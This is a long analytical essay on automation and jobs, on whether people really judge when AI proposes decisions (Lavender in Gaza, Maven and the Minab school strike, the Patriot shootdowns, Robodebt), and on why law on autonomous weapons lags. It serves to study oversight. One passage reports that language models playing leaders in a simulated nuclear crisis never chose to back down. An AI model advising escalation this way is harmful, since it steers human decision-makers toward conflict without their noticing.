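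In a 2020 paper, Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25 per cent or more and software and equipment at about 5 per cent. In an invented example, an insurer employs a clerk for $40,000 a year and could replace her with software that costs $45,000 a year before tax. At those rates the clerk costs the insurer $50,000 (40,000 × 1.25) and the software $47,250 (45,000 × 1.05). The insurer saves $2,750 by automating, even though the software uses $5,000 more in resources, assuming that the clerk's wage reflects what her work is worth elsewhere. With a 15 per cent tax on both, the clerk would cost $46,000 and the software $51,750, and the insurer would keep her.

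The insurer's calculation also leaves out most of the clerk's losses. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in the early 1980s, and found long-term earnings losses averaging about 25 per cent a year. A duty to pay severance makes the employer bear part of that loss. It also discourages so-so automation without requiring anyone to define it. An employer that expects to save $2,750 a year will not pay $40,000 in severance for that saving, but one that expects to save $30,000 a year probably will.

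Economists who oppose such limits reply that the limits harm other people. David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler studied American states whose courts had made it easier to sue over wrongful dismissal. Firms there hired and dismissed fewer people, and existing factories seemed to become less productive. Factories also used more capital per worker, so making dismissal expensive may encourage an employer to buy a machine instead of hiring someone. Autor and his colleagues called their results tentative because employment had also grown in ways their theory did not predict.

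Limits on automation may also fail to save jobs. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots created jobs on average, while those that didn't adopt them lost jobs. The adopters were already more productive, but the study still suggests that a firm prevented from automating could lose customers to a rival, perhaps one abroad. Dockworkers have some protection from this because a port cannot move overseas, but insurance claims workers have less because their employer can send claims to another country.

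Retraining has a mixed record as well. A large randomised evaluation of American job centres found little sign that funding for training raised earnings within 30 months. Programmes that worked with employers to prepare people for specific industries did much better. A law based on Leo's proposal should therefore require evidence that the clerks find decent jobs, since an insurer could easily meet a duty to send them on a course even if the course didn't lead to work.

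The hardest objection to answer is that these laws protect people who already have jobs at the expense of people looking for their first. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that workers already in factories exposed to robots mostly kept their jobs, often by taking on new tasks. New jobs in services made up for the losses in manufacturing, but young people entering the labour market bore most of the adjustment. 中财网 reports that studies of AI have so far found no mass unemployment, but a greater effect on people early in their careers.

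A graduate the insurer never hires gets no severance pay, cannot vote for its works council and is not counted in any layoff figures. Taxing software and labour more equally could help her because it would lower the cost of hiring her. An earlier version of California's bill would have required employers to report when AI led them to stop hiring for an occupation permanently. The enacted law instead requires state officials to study the subject and report by January 2028.

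## Whether people still judge when a machine proposes the decision

An insurer's directors may debate for months whether to close a department, but an officer approving a strike or an employee confirming a fraud alert may have less than a minute. The laws on weapons, credit and platform work still mostly rely on that officer or employee to judge. Journalists, official inquiries and experimenters have studied what such people do. Most of their evidence concerns whether reviewers catch factual mistakes. This is only part of moral judgement, but it matters to the rest because an officer who does not notice that a file describes the wrong man cannot properly judge whether the strike is justified.

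### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that Israel's military had used an AI system called Lavender to identify people to kill in Gaza. According to Fortune (2024), the army had previously allowed such assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative. Nover reports in *Israel’s lethal AI* that Lavender marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

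The reporter, Yuval Abraham, relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to the passage quoted in Longreads (2024), officers early in the war could adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had selected someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source called the staff a "rubber stamp" and said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The army reportedly knew that about 10 per cent of the names were errors.

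A check of the target's sex would catch very few of those errors. A man who shared a nickname with a fighter, or who had only a loose connection to an armed group, would pass it. At 20 seconds each, approving 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, 90 analysts would need a little over ten weeks. An army at war may not want to wait that long, but then its commanders have chosen the 20-second check, which the software did not require.

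The Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists, but described it as a database for cross-checking intelligence about members of armed groups. Its procedures require an analyst to examine each proposed target independently. It says that it uses AI only while gathering intelligence, and that other staff, including legal advisers, verify the target before an attack. A commander is supposed to consider the underlying sensor data, the dates of the images and any intercepted messages.

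Both accounts could be partly true, since an army can have a careful written procedure and ignore it after a shock like the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Abraham's sources describe practice, which is what matters here, but outsiders cannot question them. Later papers add less evidence than they seem to. For example, *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) cites Jessica Dorsey's estimate that only about 90 per cent of the targets were legitimate, but that figure appears to come from Abraham's reporting. The Israeli military could settle much of the dispute by releasing its computer logs, which should show when an officer opened and approved each file.

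### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials counted at least 156 dead, 120 of them children. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). A State Department official said the Trump administration did not find the mission's report credible.

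American forces planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, decision-support software made by Palantir. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and suggests which unit should attack a target and how, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that American forces carried out 13,500 strikes, almost all with Maven's support. Pentagon policy still required people to select every target (Defense One, 2026).

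In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) counts more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. The time spent reviewing each target can't be worked out from that rate, because many people worked at once and planners had listed some of the sites years earlier. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to check that targets were legitimate. Nobody has published how long anyone spent on Minab.

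The better evidence suggests that people identified the school as a target, although Küsters and Conradie write that it seems increasingly certain that Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven, did so. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quotes military sources who think the compound was on a target list that analysts had compiled over decades. Defense One reports that the building belonged to the adjacent Iranian base until someone fenced it off between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post (2026) and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also attribute the strike to faulty intelligence or old data.

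According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, an analyst recorded the change to the building in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after it changed, but nobody updated the database. The images they used were seven years old. A separate check of the intelligence behind a target is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone carried one out for this target.

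Minab is therefore weak evidence that officers defer to AI, but it shows more clearly how several reviews can fail together. If three reviewers work from separate information and each misses one error in ten, all three will miss the same error only once in a thousand cases (0.1³). If all three read the same outdated entry, the second and third will rarely catch an error that the first missed. Albergotti's sources say that people would have rechecked the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours, but without older and newer images side by side they had little reason to doubt that the building was military.

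Defense One argues that Maven moves faster than people can validate its steps. That speed may have kept people from finding the Minab error, because a command that strikes 1,000 targets in a day can re-examine each one less thoroughly than one that strikes fifty. Speed did not create the error, though, which had gone uncorrected for about ten years.

In an earlier case the software did make the proposal. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that people had missed. Detecting the vehicle did not show why its passengers were on the road. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim.

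Shabibi also examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. The comparison cannot show that Maven caused harm either, because the military keeps secret how many strikes Maven assisted.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their equipment for communicating with other units had not arrived, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet, killing its pilot.

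Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, which the military made more likely by defaulting to the automated settings. A crew that waited might have died if the object had been a missile, so it would be unfair to call the Tornado decision mere laziness.

The crew had no sense of how often such an alarm would be false. A US Defense Science Board task force later counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. If every flight had passed a Patriot's radar and the software had mistaken one aircraft in a thousand for a missile (an error rate invented for illustration), crews would have faced 41 false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. So 82 per cent of the alarms (41 out of 50) would have been false, even though the software identified 99.9 per cent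 of aircraft correctly. A crew that knew this would have had good reason to look for a second sign, such as the object's speed or a change of course.

### What experiments have measured

Horowitz and Kahn gave a similar task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and only part of the aircraft visible. In most of these rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the respondent could switch to it. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was well tested, and whether it was right.

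Respondents switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, but this understates the adviser's influence. If the advice was right in a random half of those rounds, it should have contradicted a respondent's first answer about half the time. Few people would switch after an adviser agreed with them, so respondents probably switched in nearly half of the rounds where the adviser disagreed.

The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short course might therefore make an operator trust AI more. The figure for the best-informed is uncertain, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents got both knowledge questions completely right. The study also counted switches to correct advice, so a lower rate isn't always better. The respondents were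 members of the public, who had no comrades to protect and whose mistakes killed nobody.

People can rely on software even when better information is in front of them. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft with gauges that were always right. Some also had a less reliable automated aid meant to alert them to events. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges.

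The closest test of economic decisions is an experiment published in 2025 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose among job or loan applicants. Some received recommendations from a generic AI system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the software.

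These professionals may not have been careless. Discrimination shows up as a pattern across hundreds of decisions, which someone comparing two applicants cannot see. An auditor with all the decisions in one spreadsheet could find the pattern in an afternoon. Individual review is better suited to catching errors such as a debt recorded on the wrong person's file.

Language models add a difficulty because they can give fluent explanations for wrong answers. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, warns that commanders are more likely to accept false analysis when it sounds persuasive. Evidence from medicine supports this. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared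 with 85 per cent for the others. The trial was small, but all the doctors had been trained in using AI and were free to ignore the advice.

The advice may also lean consistently in one direction. Küsters and Conradie describe a 2026 study in which three language models, including GPT-5.2, played leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. None ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw. An officer given such advice in a real crisis might find each recommendation reasonable and not notice that none of them was to back down.

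### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair

Under the Robodebt scheme, Australia's government took people out of the process of checking for welfare overpayments. From 2015, the welfare department compared the income people had reported with their annual tax records. Where these differed, its software often spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would assume that her annual income of $13,000 came to $500 in every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported nothing, and calculate that she had been overpaid.

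Before Robodebt, staff investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for payslips. Under the scheme, the department left recipients to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes years after they had thrown their payslips away. The department unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Some officials did judge, and judged correctly. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled in several cases that average income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. An appeal would have risked a public ruling, whereas the tribunal did not publish decisions at Carney's level. His rulings helped the people whose cases he heard but had almost no effect on the scheme, which continued until late 2019.

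Officials were involved throughout the Dutch childcare benefits affair. From 2013 the tax authority used software to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the official received no information about why the software had given a high score. An official who sees only that a mother is "high risk" knows that something is supposed to be wrong with her file, and may keep looking until they find something they can treat as an error.

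But the worst harm came next, when the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back from parents who had made a small mistake, such as failing to prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. Judges upheld this harsh reading of the law for years. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the government resigned in January 2021. Better information about the scores would have spared some of them an investigation, but it would not have helped a parent who had made a real but trivial mistake, because officials and judges had stopped asking whether the penalty was fair.

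### Why reviewers give way

Time pressure is the most obvious reason people accept a machine's proposal, but fear of the consequences of disagreeing may matter as much. From 2014, Polish labour offices used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different kinds of help. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Campaigners who studied the system attributed this partly to lack of time and partly to clerks' fear of trouble with their supervisors.

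Unequal penalties can lead a clerk to confirm a decision she thinks is probably wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a probability p that the software is wrong. She suffers a penalty of 1 if she follows it when it is wrong, because everyone follows the software, and a penalty of 10 if she overrules it when it is right, because the mistake is hers alone. Overruling is safer for her only if p × 1 > (1 − p) × 10, so p must exceed 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A clerk who is 80 per cent sure that the software is wrong will still click "confirm". If both mistakes carried the same penalty, she would overrule the software whenever she thought it more likely to be wrong than right.

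Senior people may benefit when a machine proposes the decision. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler warns that AI can act as a "moral car wash", because layers of computation and confidence scores let commanders see a killing as technically authorised rather than as their own choice. He rejects the claim that AI makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible, and blames any gap in responsibility on how institutions choose to use the software.

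The more accurate software is, the harder it is for people to stay attentive when checking it. A clerk who handles a hundred recommendations a day should see about one error a day if one in a hundred is wrong, but only one about every ten working days if one in a thousand is wrong. Between errors, she sees about 999 correct recommendations and learns to trust the software.

Over time, reviewers may lose the skill they need to disagree with a machine. Filler cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor's argument that people keep their moral judgement only by practising it. The best measurements of skill loss come from medicine. After four Polish clinics introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies, experienced doctors working without it found growths in 22 per cent of examinations, down from 28 per cent. The study compared results before and after the AI was introduced, so something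 else may have caused the drop. Moral skill is harder to measure than the ability to spot a growth, and nobody has shown that it declines in the same way.

Experience only partly protects people from following a machine's wrong suggestion. In a German study published in 2023, radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right in 20 per cent of cases and the most experienced in 46 per cent.

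### The nearest person gets the blame

If reviewers so often defer to the machine, requiring a reviewer may mainly determine who is punished. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its designers.

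Elish developed the idea from historical accidents. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots misread the situation and stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. Much of the public discussion was about their errors. Elish also points to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at the hardest moment.

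A later case fits the pattern, though not perfectly. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone and deserved some of the blame. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that nearly always drove itself, and accident investigators criticised the company for not guarding against the resulting boredom.

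Sparrow worries about a responsibility gap that leaves nobody to blame. Elish describes the opposite danger, that a court blames somebody and stops looking. If an American tribunal convicted only the last officer to approve the Minab strike, it would overlook the disconnected databases. A US official told CNN that the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026).

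Filler's remedy is to hold commanders responsible for what they build. Under US Navy regulations, a captain who is asleep when her ship collides with another is still responsible, because she should have trained a crew that could sail safely without her. If the same standard were applied to Lavender, whoever decided that 20 seconds of review was enough would face the most scrutiny.

The legal scholar Ben Green reached a similar conclusion about government. In a 2022 article he examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and the promise that a person will check the results reassures the public, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed software. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a given decision at all, and to show evidence that its form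 of oversight works. The public could review that justification before the agency used the algorithm.

Green's proposal is demanding, and an agency could commission a flattering study. It still seems a better starting point than the usual duty of human review, because the agency must prove, rather than assume, that its reviewers catch errors.

### When review improves decisions

Some of the evidence is encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a score that estimates the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

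The call workers had evidence of their own, because they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records. Lavender's reviewers reportedly did not use such evidence. The study of the call workers is more convincing than a laboratory result because it examined real decisions, but it covers only one agency. The Skitka experiment also suggests that people may ignore separate evidence unless something prompts them to look at it.

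One such prompt is to make reviewers decide before they see the machine's advice. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked people to choose ingredients for healthier meals with advice from a simulated AI. People followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide first, ask for the advice or wait for it than when they received it immediately with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so staff who can choose their own software will probably not choose one. The participants were online volunteers, and nobody has shown that the effect lasts through months of routine work.

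The evidence that more time helps is thin. In the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's study, respondents switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice. But those rounds both gave them less time and hid the aircraft more, so the study does not isolate the effect of time. At Minab, reviewers had years and still missed the school. Time seems necessary for judgement, since nobody can weigh a stranger's life in 20 seconds, but extra time does not help someone who has no new information to consider.

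There is better evidence for giving people feedback. In the experiments on predicting reoffending, people did worst compared with the algorithm when nobody told them how their earlier predictions had turned out. Armed forces often go without such feedback. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the answer after an attack. According to CNN, commanders had not ordered the standard intelligence review of the Minab strike by early July, and only a handful of officers could read investigators' interviews with the people involved. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced the review. Even so, officers who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the interviews.

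Experiments have tested the authority to refuse less than any other condition, because laboratory volunteers can always refuse. The evidence that this authority matters comes from cases such as the Polish labour offices, where clerks formally had it but were afraid to use it.

Review also works better on some tasks than on others. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI when they were worse. Analysts had a lot to add to software like Maven, which identified objects with about 60 per cent accuracy, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times.

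As software improves, this reason for review weakens for questions such as whether an object is a tank, as Huq would expect. None of these experiments measured how well people judge whether destroying the tank is worth the expected deaths nearby, because there is no answer key for that judgement. A sensible law might therefore let software alone identify the object in some cases, so that people can spend their time on the rest of the decision.

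### What a legal duty would have to specify

The reported practice with Lavender and the work of the officials who examined the Dutch files would both have formally met a duty to have "a human decision". To ensure more than a signature, lawmakers would have to regulate the conditions in which the person works. The table uses illustrative numbers to show what this could mean for a list of proposed targets and for the closure of drivers' accounts.

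| Condition | Proposed targets | Account closures | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | At most 10 names per officer per day | At most 20 closures per employee per day | Computer logs |
| Separate evidence | An image less than 7 days old and one source the software did not use | The driver's own explanation | The dates and sources in each file |
| First view | The officer records a view before seeing the score | The employee does the same | The order of the entries |
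| Refusal | Approving takes as much paperwork as refusing | The same, with no quota for closures | Forms, targets and staff appraisals |
| Feedback | An assessment after every strike, which the officer sees | Results of appeals go to the employee who decided | Whether the results arrived |

The rule requiring recent images might have saved the school in Minab, where the images were seven years old. A junior officer could apply it, and nobody would have to define judgement. But an army could not strike a target that cloud had hidden for a week unless it had another way to observe it.

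Recording a first view is harder when the software has picked the names, because the officer already knows that everyone on the list is a suspect. An army could mix in files on people the software had not flagged, much as the police put innocent people in an identity parade. An officer who found the unflagged people just as suspicious would have reason to doubt the evidence against the others.

Inspectors would also need to find out whether the reviewers catch errors, and the share of recommendations they reject is a poor guide. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 fraud alerts are wrong. A careful employee might reject 50 alerts, including 40 of the wrong ones. An employee who rejected every twentieth alert without reading it would also reject 50, but would catch only two or three of the wrong ones on average. An inspector could tell the two apart by planting false alerts and counting how many each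 employee rejects. Armies should plant false targets only in exercises, since a planted target that a reviewer approved in wartime could get someone killed.

Planted errors test whether an officer pays attention to the facts. To test whether the officer has weighed the harm, an inspector would have to read the officer's reasons and check whether they mention anything specific to the attack, such as a family next door or the option of waiting until morning. Software could write such reasons too, so the inspector would sometimes have to question the officer in person. This is slow and fallible, but courts examine the reasons of officials and judges in much the same way.

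The duty of review should fall mainly on the organisation. If a platform sets a quota that leaves 90 seconds for each case, the law should hold the platform and the manager who set the quota responsible for the result. It should punish the employee only for carelessness that the working conditions do not explain. Otherwise each new duty of review will leave employees to take the blame for results they had little control over.

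Some decisions cannot meet these conditions. A crew with a minute to stop a missile has no time for a second source or a written view, so the law would do better to place the duty on the officer who decides beforehand whether to switch on the automatic mode.

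## Whether law moves too slowly for AI

The claim that law is too slow for AI contains two complaints. One is that legislators take years to regulate software that engineers change every month. The other is that people cannot exercise judgement at all once machines act within seconds. Passing laws faster would not solve the second problem, for example when a crew has only a minute to stop a missile.

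### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

In 2011, the law professor Gary Marchant edited a book with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert on the pacing problem, the lag of law behind technology. Marchant argued that laws go out of date because legislators write them for existing technology, and that legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower at updating them. The UN and the Red Cross described a similar lag in a joint statement in August 2026. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that they think weapons development at "record speed" has widened the gap between technology and regulation.

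Legislators who hurry risk writing rules for the wrong faults. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. He argued that a new technology is easy to change while few people use it, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people have built their work around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Legislators who regulated hiring software when the first firms bought it would have been guessing about its faults, but if they wait for audits, they have to deal with thousands of firms that have already closed their recruitment departments.

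Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies and policies they could easily reverse if their choices proved wrong, as he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. By that test, an army that buys a few autonomous drones and keeps its trained operators is in a better position than one that dismisses them.

The ICRC (2026) warns that the risks of autonomous weapons will be "far harder to contain" after armies have deployed them widely, which is the later half of the dilemma. The earlier half, a lack of knowledge, is no longer much of a reason to delay, since governments have been studying these weapons for thirteen years.

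### Thirteen years in Geneva

The parties to the CCW decided in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and held informal meetings from 2014. In 2016 they set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. In 2023 the parties asked it to formulate "elements of an instrument", without saying whether the instrument would be binding. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC urged governments to conclude a treaty by 2026, according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

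Little of this time was spent drafting. From 2024 to 2026 the experts met for ten days a year. The parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, by Reaching Critical Will's count, because they used a shortened format and skipped the general debate.

Support for negotiations grew anyway. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them.

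On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The votes against came from Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States had voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, though that resolution mainly asked for a report. The treaty's supporters may therefore have lost an important country's vote because of the delay.

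The 163 votes may include governments that don't want a treaty, because an "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines. A count made halfway through the Review Conference in November measures support for a treaty more directly. Stop Killer Robots published it under the title *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

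Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 instead.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to Schialer's proposal between 16 and 21 November. Løvold favours a treaty, and some of the account relies on what delegates said in corridors. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority backed the proposal early in the week, but by Thursday evening every operative part was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark words not yet agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".

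On Friday somebody proposed a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed to know what that was. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

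The experts have until 2028 to draft an instrument whose legal form is still open. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The decision is a small advance, because the experts may now draft a whole instrument, where previously they worked only on its elements. But the parties will have to agree by consensus again in 2028, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Israel with the United States and Russia among those whose opposition diluted the deal.

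The pacing problem is a poor explanation for most of this delay. The drafters kept up with the technology and had a text that dozens of governments were ready to negotiate on, but a few governments that did not want binding rules could stop the rest. More meeting days would not have changed that. The delay still matters for civilians, because armies keep buying the weapons while diplomats negotiate the wording.

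### The AI Act's high-risk duties

No single government could veto the EU's AI Act, but it still took more than three years to become law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with a short list of banned uses and a longer list of high-risk ones. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The proposal had no separate rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT, which firms can adapt to thousands of uses, so legislators had to add some during negotiations. They reached agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

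The bans took effect in February 2025, and most of the high-risk duties were due in August 2026. Firms were meant to be able to show compliance by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. That July, the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause. In November the Commission proposed a delay. Legislators then moved the duties for credit scoring, hiring and similar uses to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028. Loan applicants rejected by a bank's software will therefore get these protections more than six and a half years after the law was first proposed.

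Marchant's two reasons for the lag apply to different rules here. The rules on general-purpose models fit his first reason, because the draft was out of date before anyone had voted on it. But the duty of human oversight in Article 14 stayed much as the Commission wrote it in 2021, including the warning about automation bias. It would apply just as well to a bank that replaced its old scoring program with a language model, so the technology did not overtake it. The institutions were slow to prepare for the duty, and the firms that would have to comply asked for more time.

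Article 22 of the GDPR already gives the applicant some protection. It is based on the French law of 1978, whose drafters had never seen a credit score computed by machine learning, yet the EU Court of Justice applied the same idea to SCHUFA in 2023 without great difficulty.

### Lasers and landmines

Governments have sometimes banned a weapon before any army relied on it. Sweden and Switzerland raised blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the ICRC then held meetings of doctors, engineers and lawyers to establish what the lasers would do to the eye. By 1995 several countries were developing them, and a Chinese firm was showing a portable model at arms fairs. That September the United States, which had resisted a ban, announced that it would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently. In October the CCW's parties adopted a protocol banning such lasers, under the same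 consensus rule that blocked agreement in 2026.

Armies gave up little under the ban on blinding laser weapons, because lasers that measure distance or guide bombs stayed legal, even if they sometimes blind somebody by accident. Military planners could also easily imagine their own soldiers coming home blind. The ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people is similarly narrow and would still allow missile defences, but governments kept it out of the experts' text. Each year more armies have something to lose by accepting it.

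The landmine treaty was agreed quickly, but decades after armies began using anti-personnel mines on a large scale in the Second World War. Campaigners began to press for a ban in 1992. Many governments thought the CCW's restrictions on mines, adopted in May 1996, were far too weak. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban.

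Austria drafted a text, and delegates settled it in under three weeks in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when it did not get them. In December, 122 states signed. Russia and China never joined, and several European states have since left.

The table compares these laws with the two slower ones. The times are only a rough guide because they are measured from different starting points. The landmine treaty, for instance, took five years counting from the start of the campaign.

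| Subject | Start | Result | Time | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Raised at a Red Cross conference, 1986 | Protocol, October 1995 | 9 years | Consensus |
| Anti-personnel mines | Canada's invitation, October 1996 | Signing, December 1997 | 14 months | Two-thirds of the states present |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Main duties apply, December 2027 | Over 6½ years | A large majority of governments, and the European Parliament |
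| Autonomous weapons | First CCW decision, November 2013 | Draft due, 2028 | About 15 years, for a draft | Consensus |

Løvold concludes that governments serious about autonomous weapons will have to leave the CCW, as the opponents of landmines did. The Oslo precedent suggests that they could write a treaty within a year or two. But they would find it harder to win public support. By 1996 surgeons had treated thousands of people who had stepped on mines, and nobody could doubt what had injured them. When a drone kills a farmer, the wreckage may not show whether an operator or the software chose him as the target, and the army that sent it has no reason to tell anyone.

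A treaty can also fail even if it is adopted in time. In *Navigating the Minefield*, a paper for the US Army War College, Bell (2025) recalls the old naval rule that a warship must stop a merchant ship and make its crew safe before sinking it. After German submarines sank ships without warning in the First World War, governments reasserted the rule in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. In the Second World War, the United States, which had promoted such rules, waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

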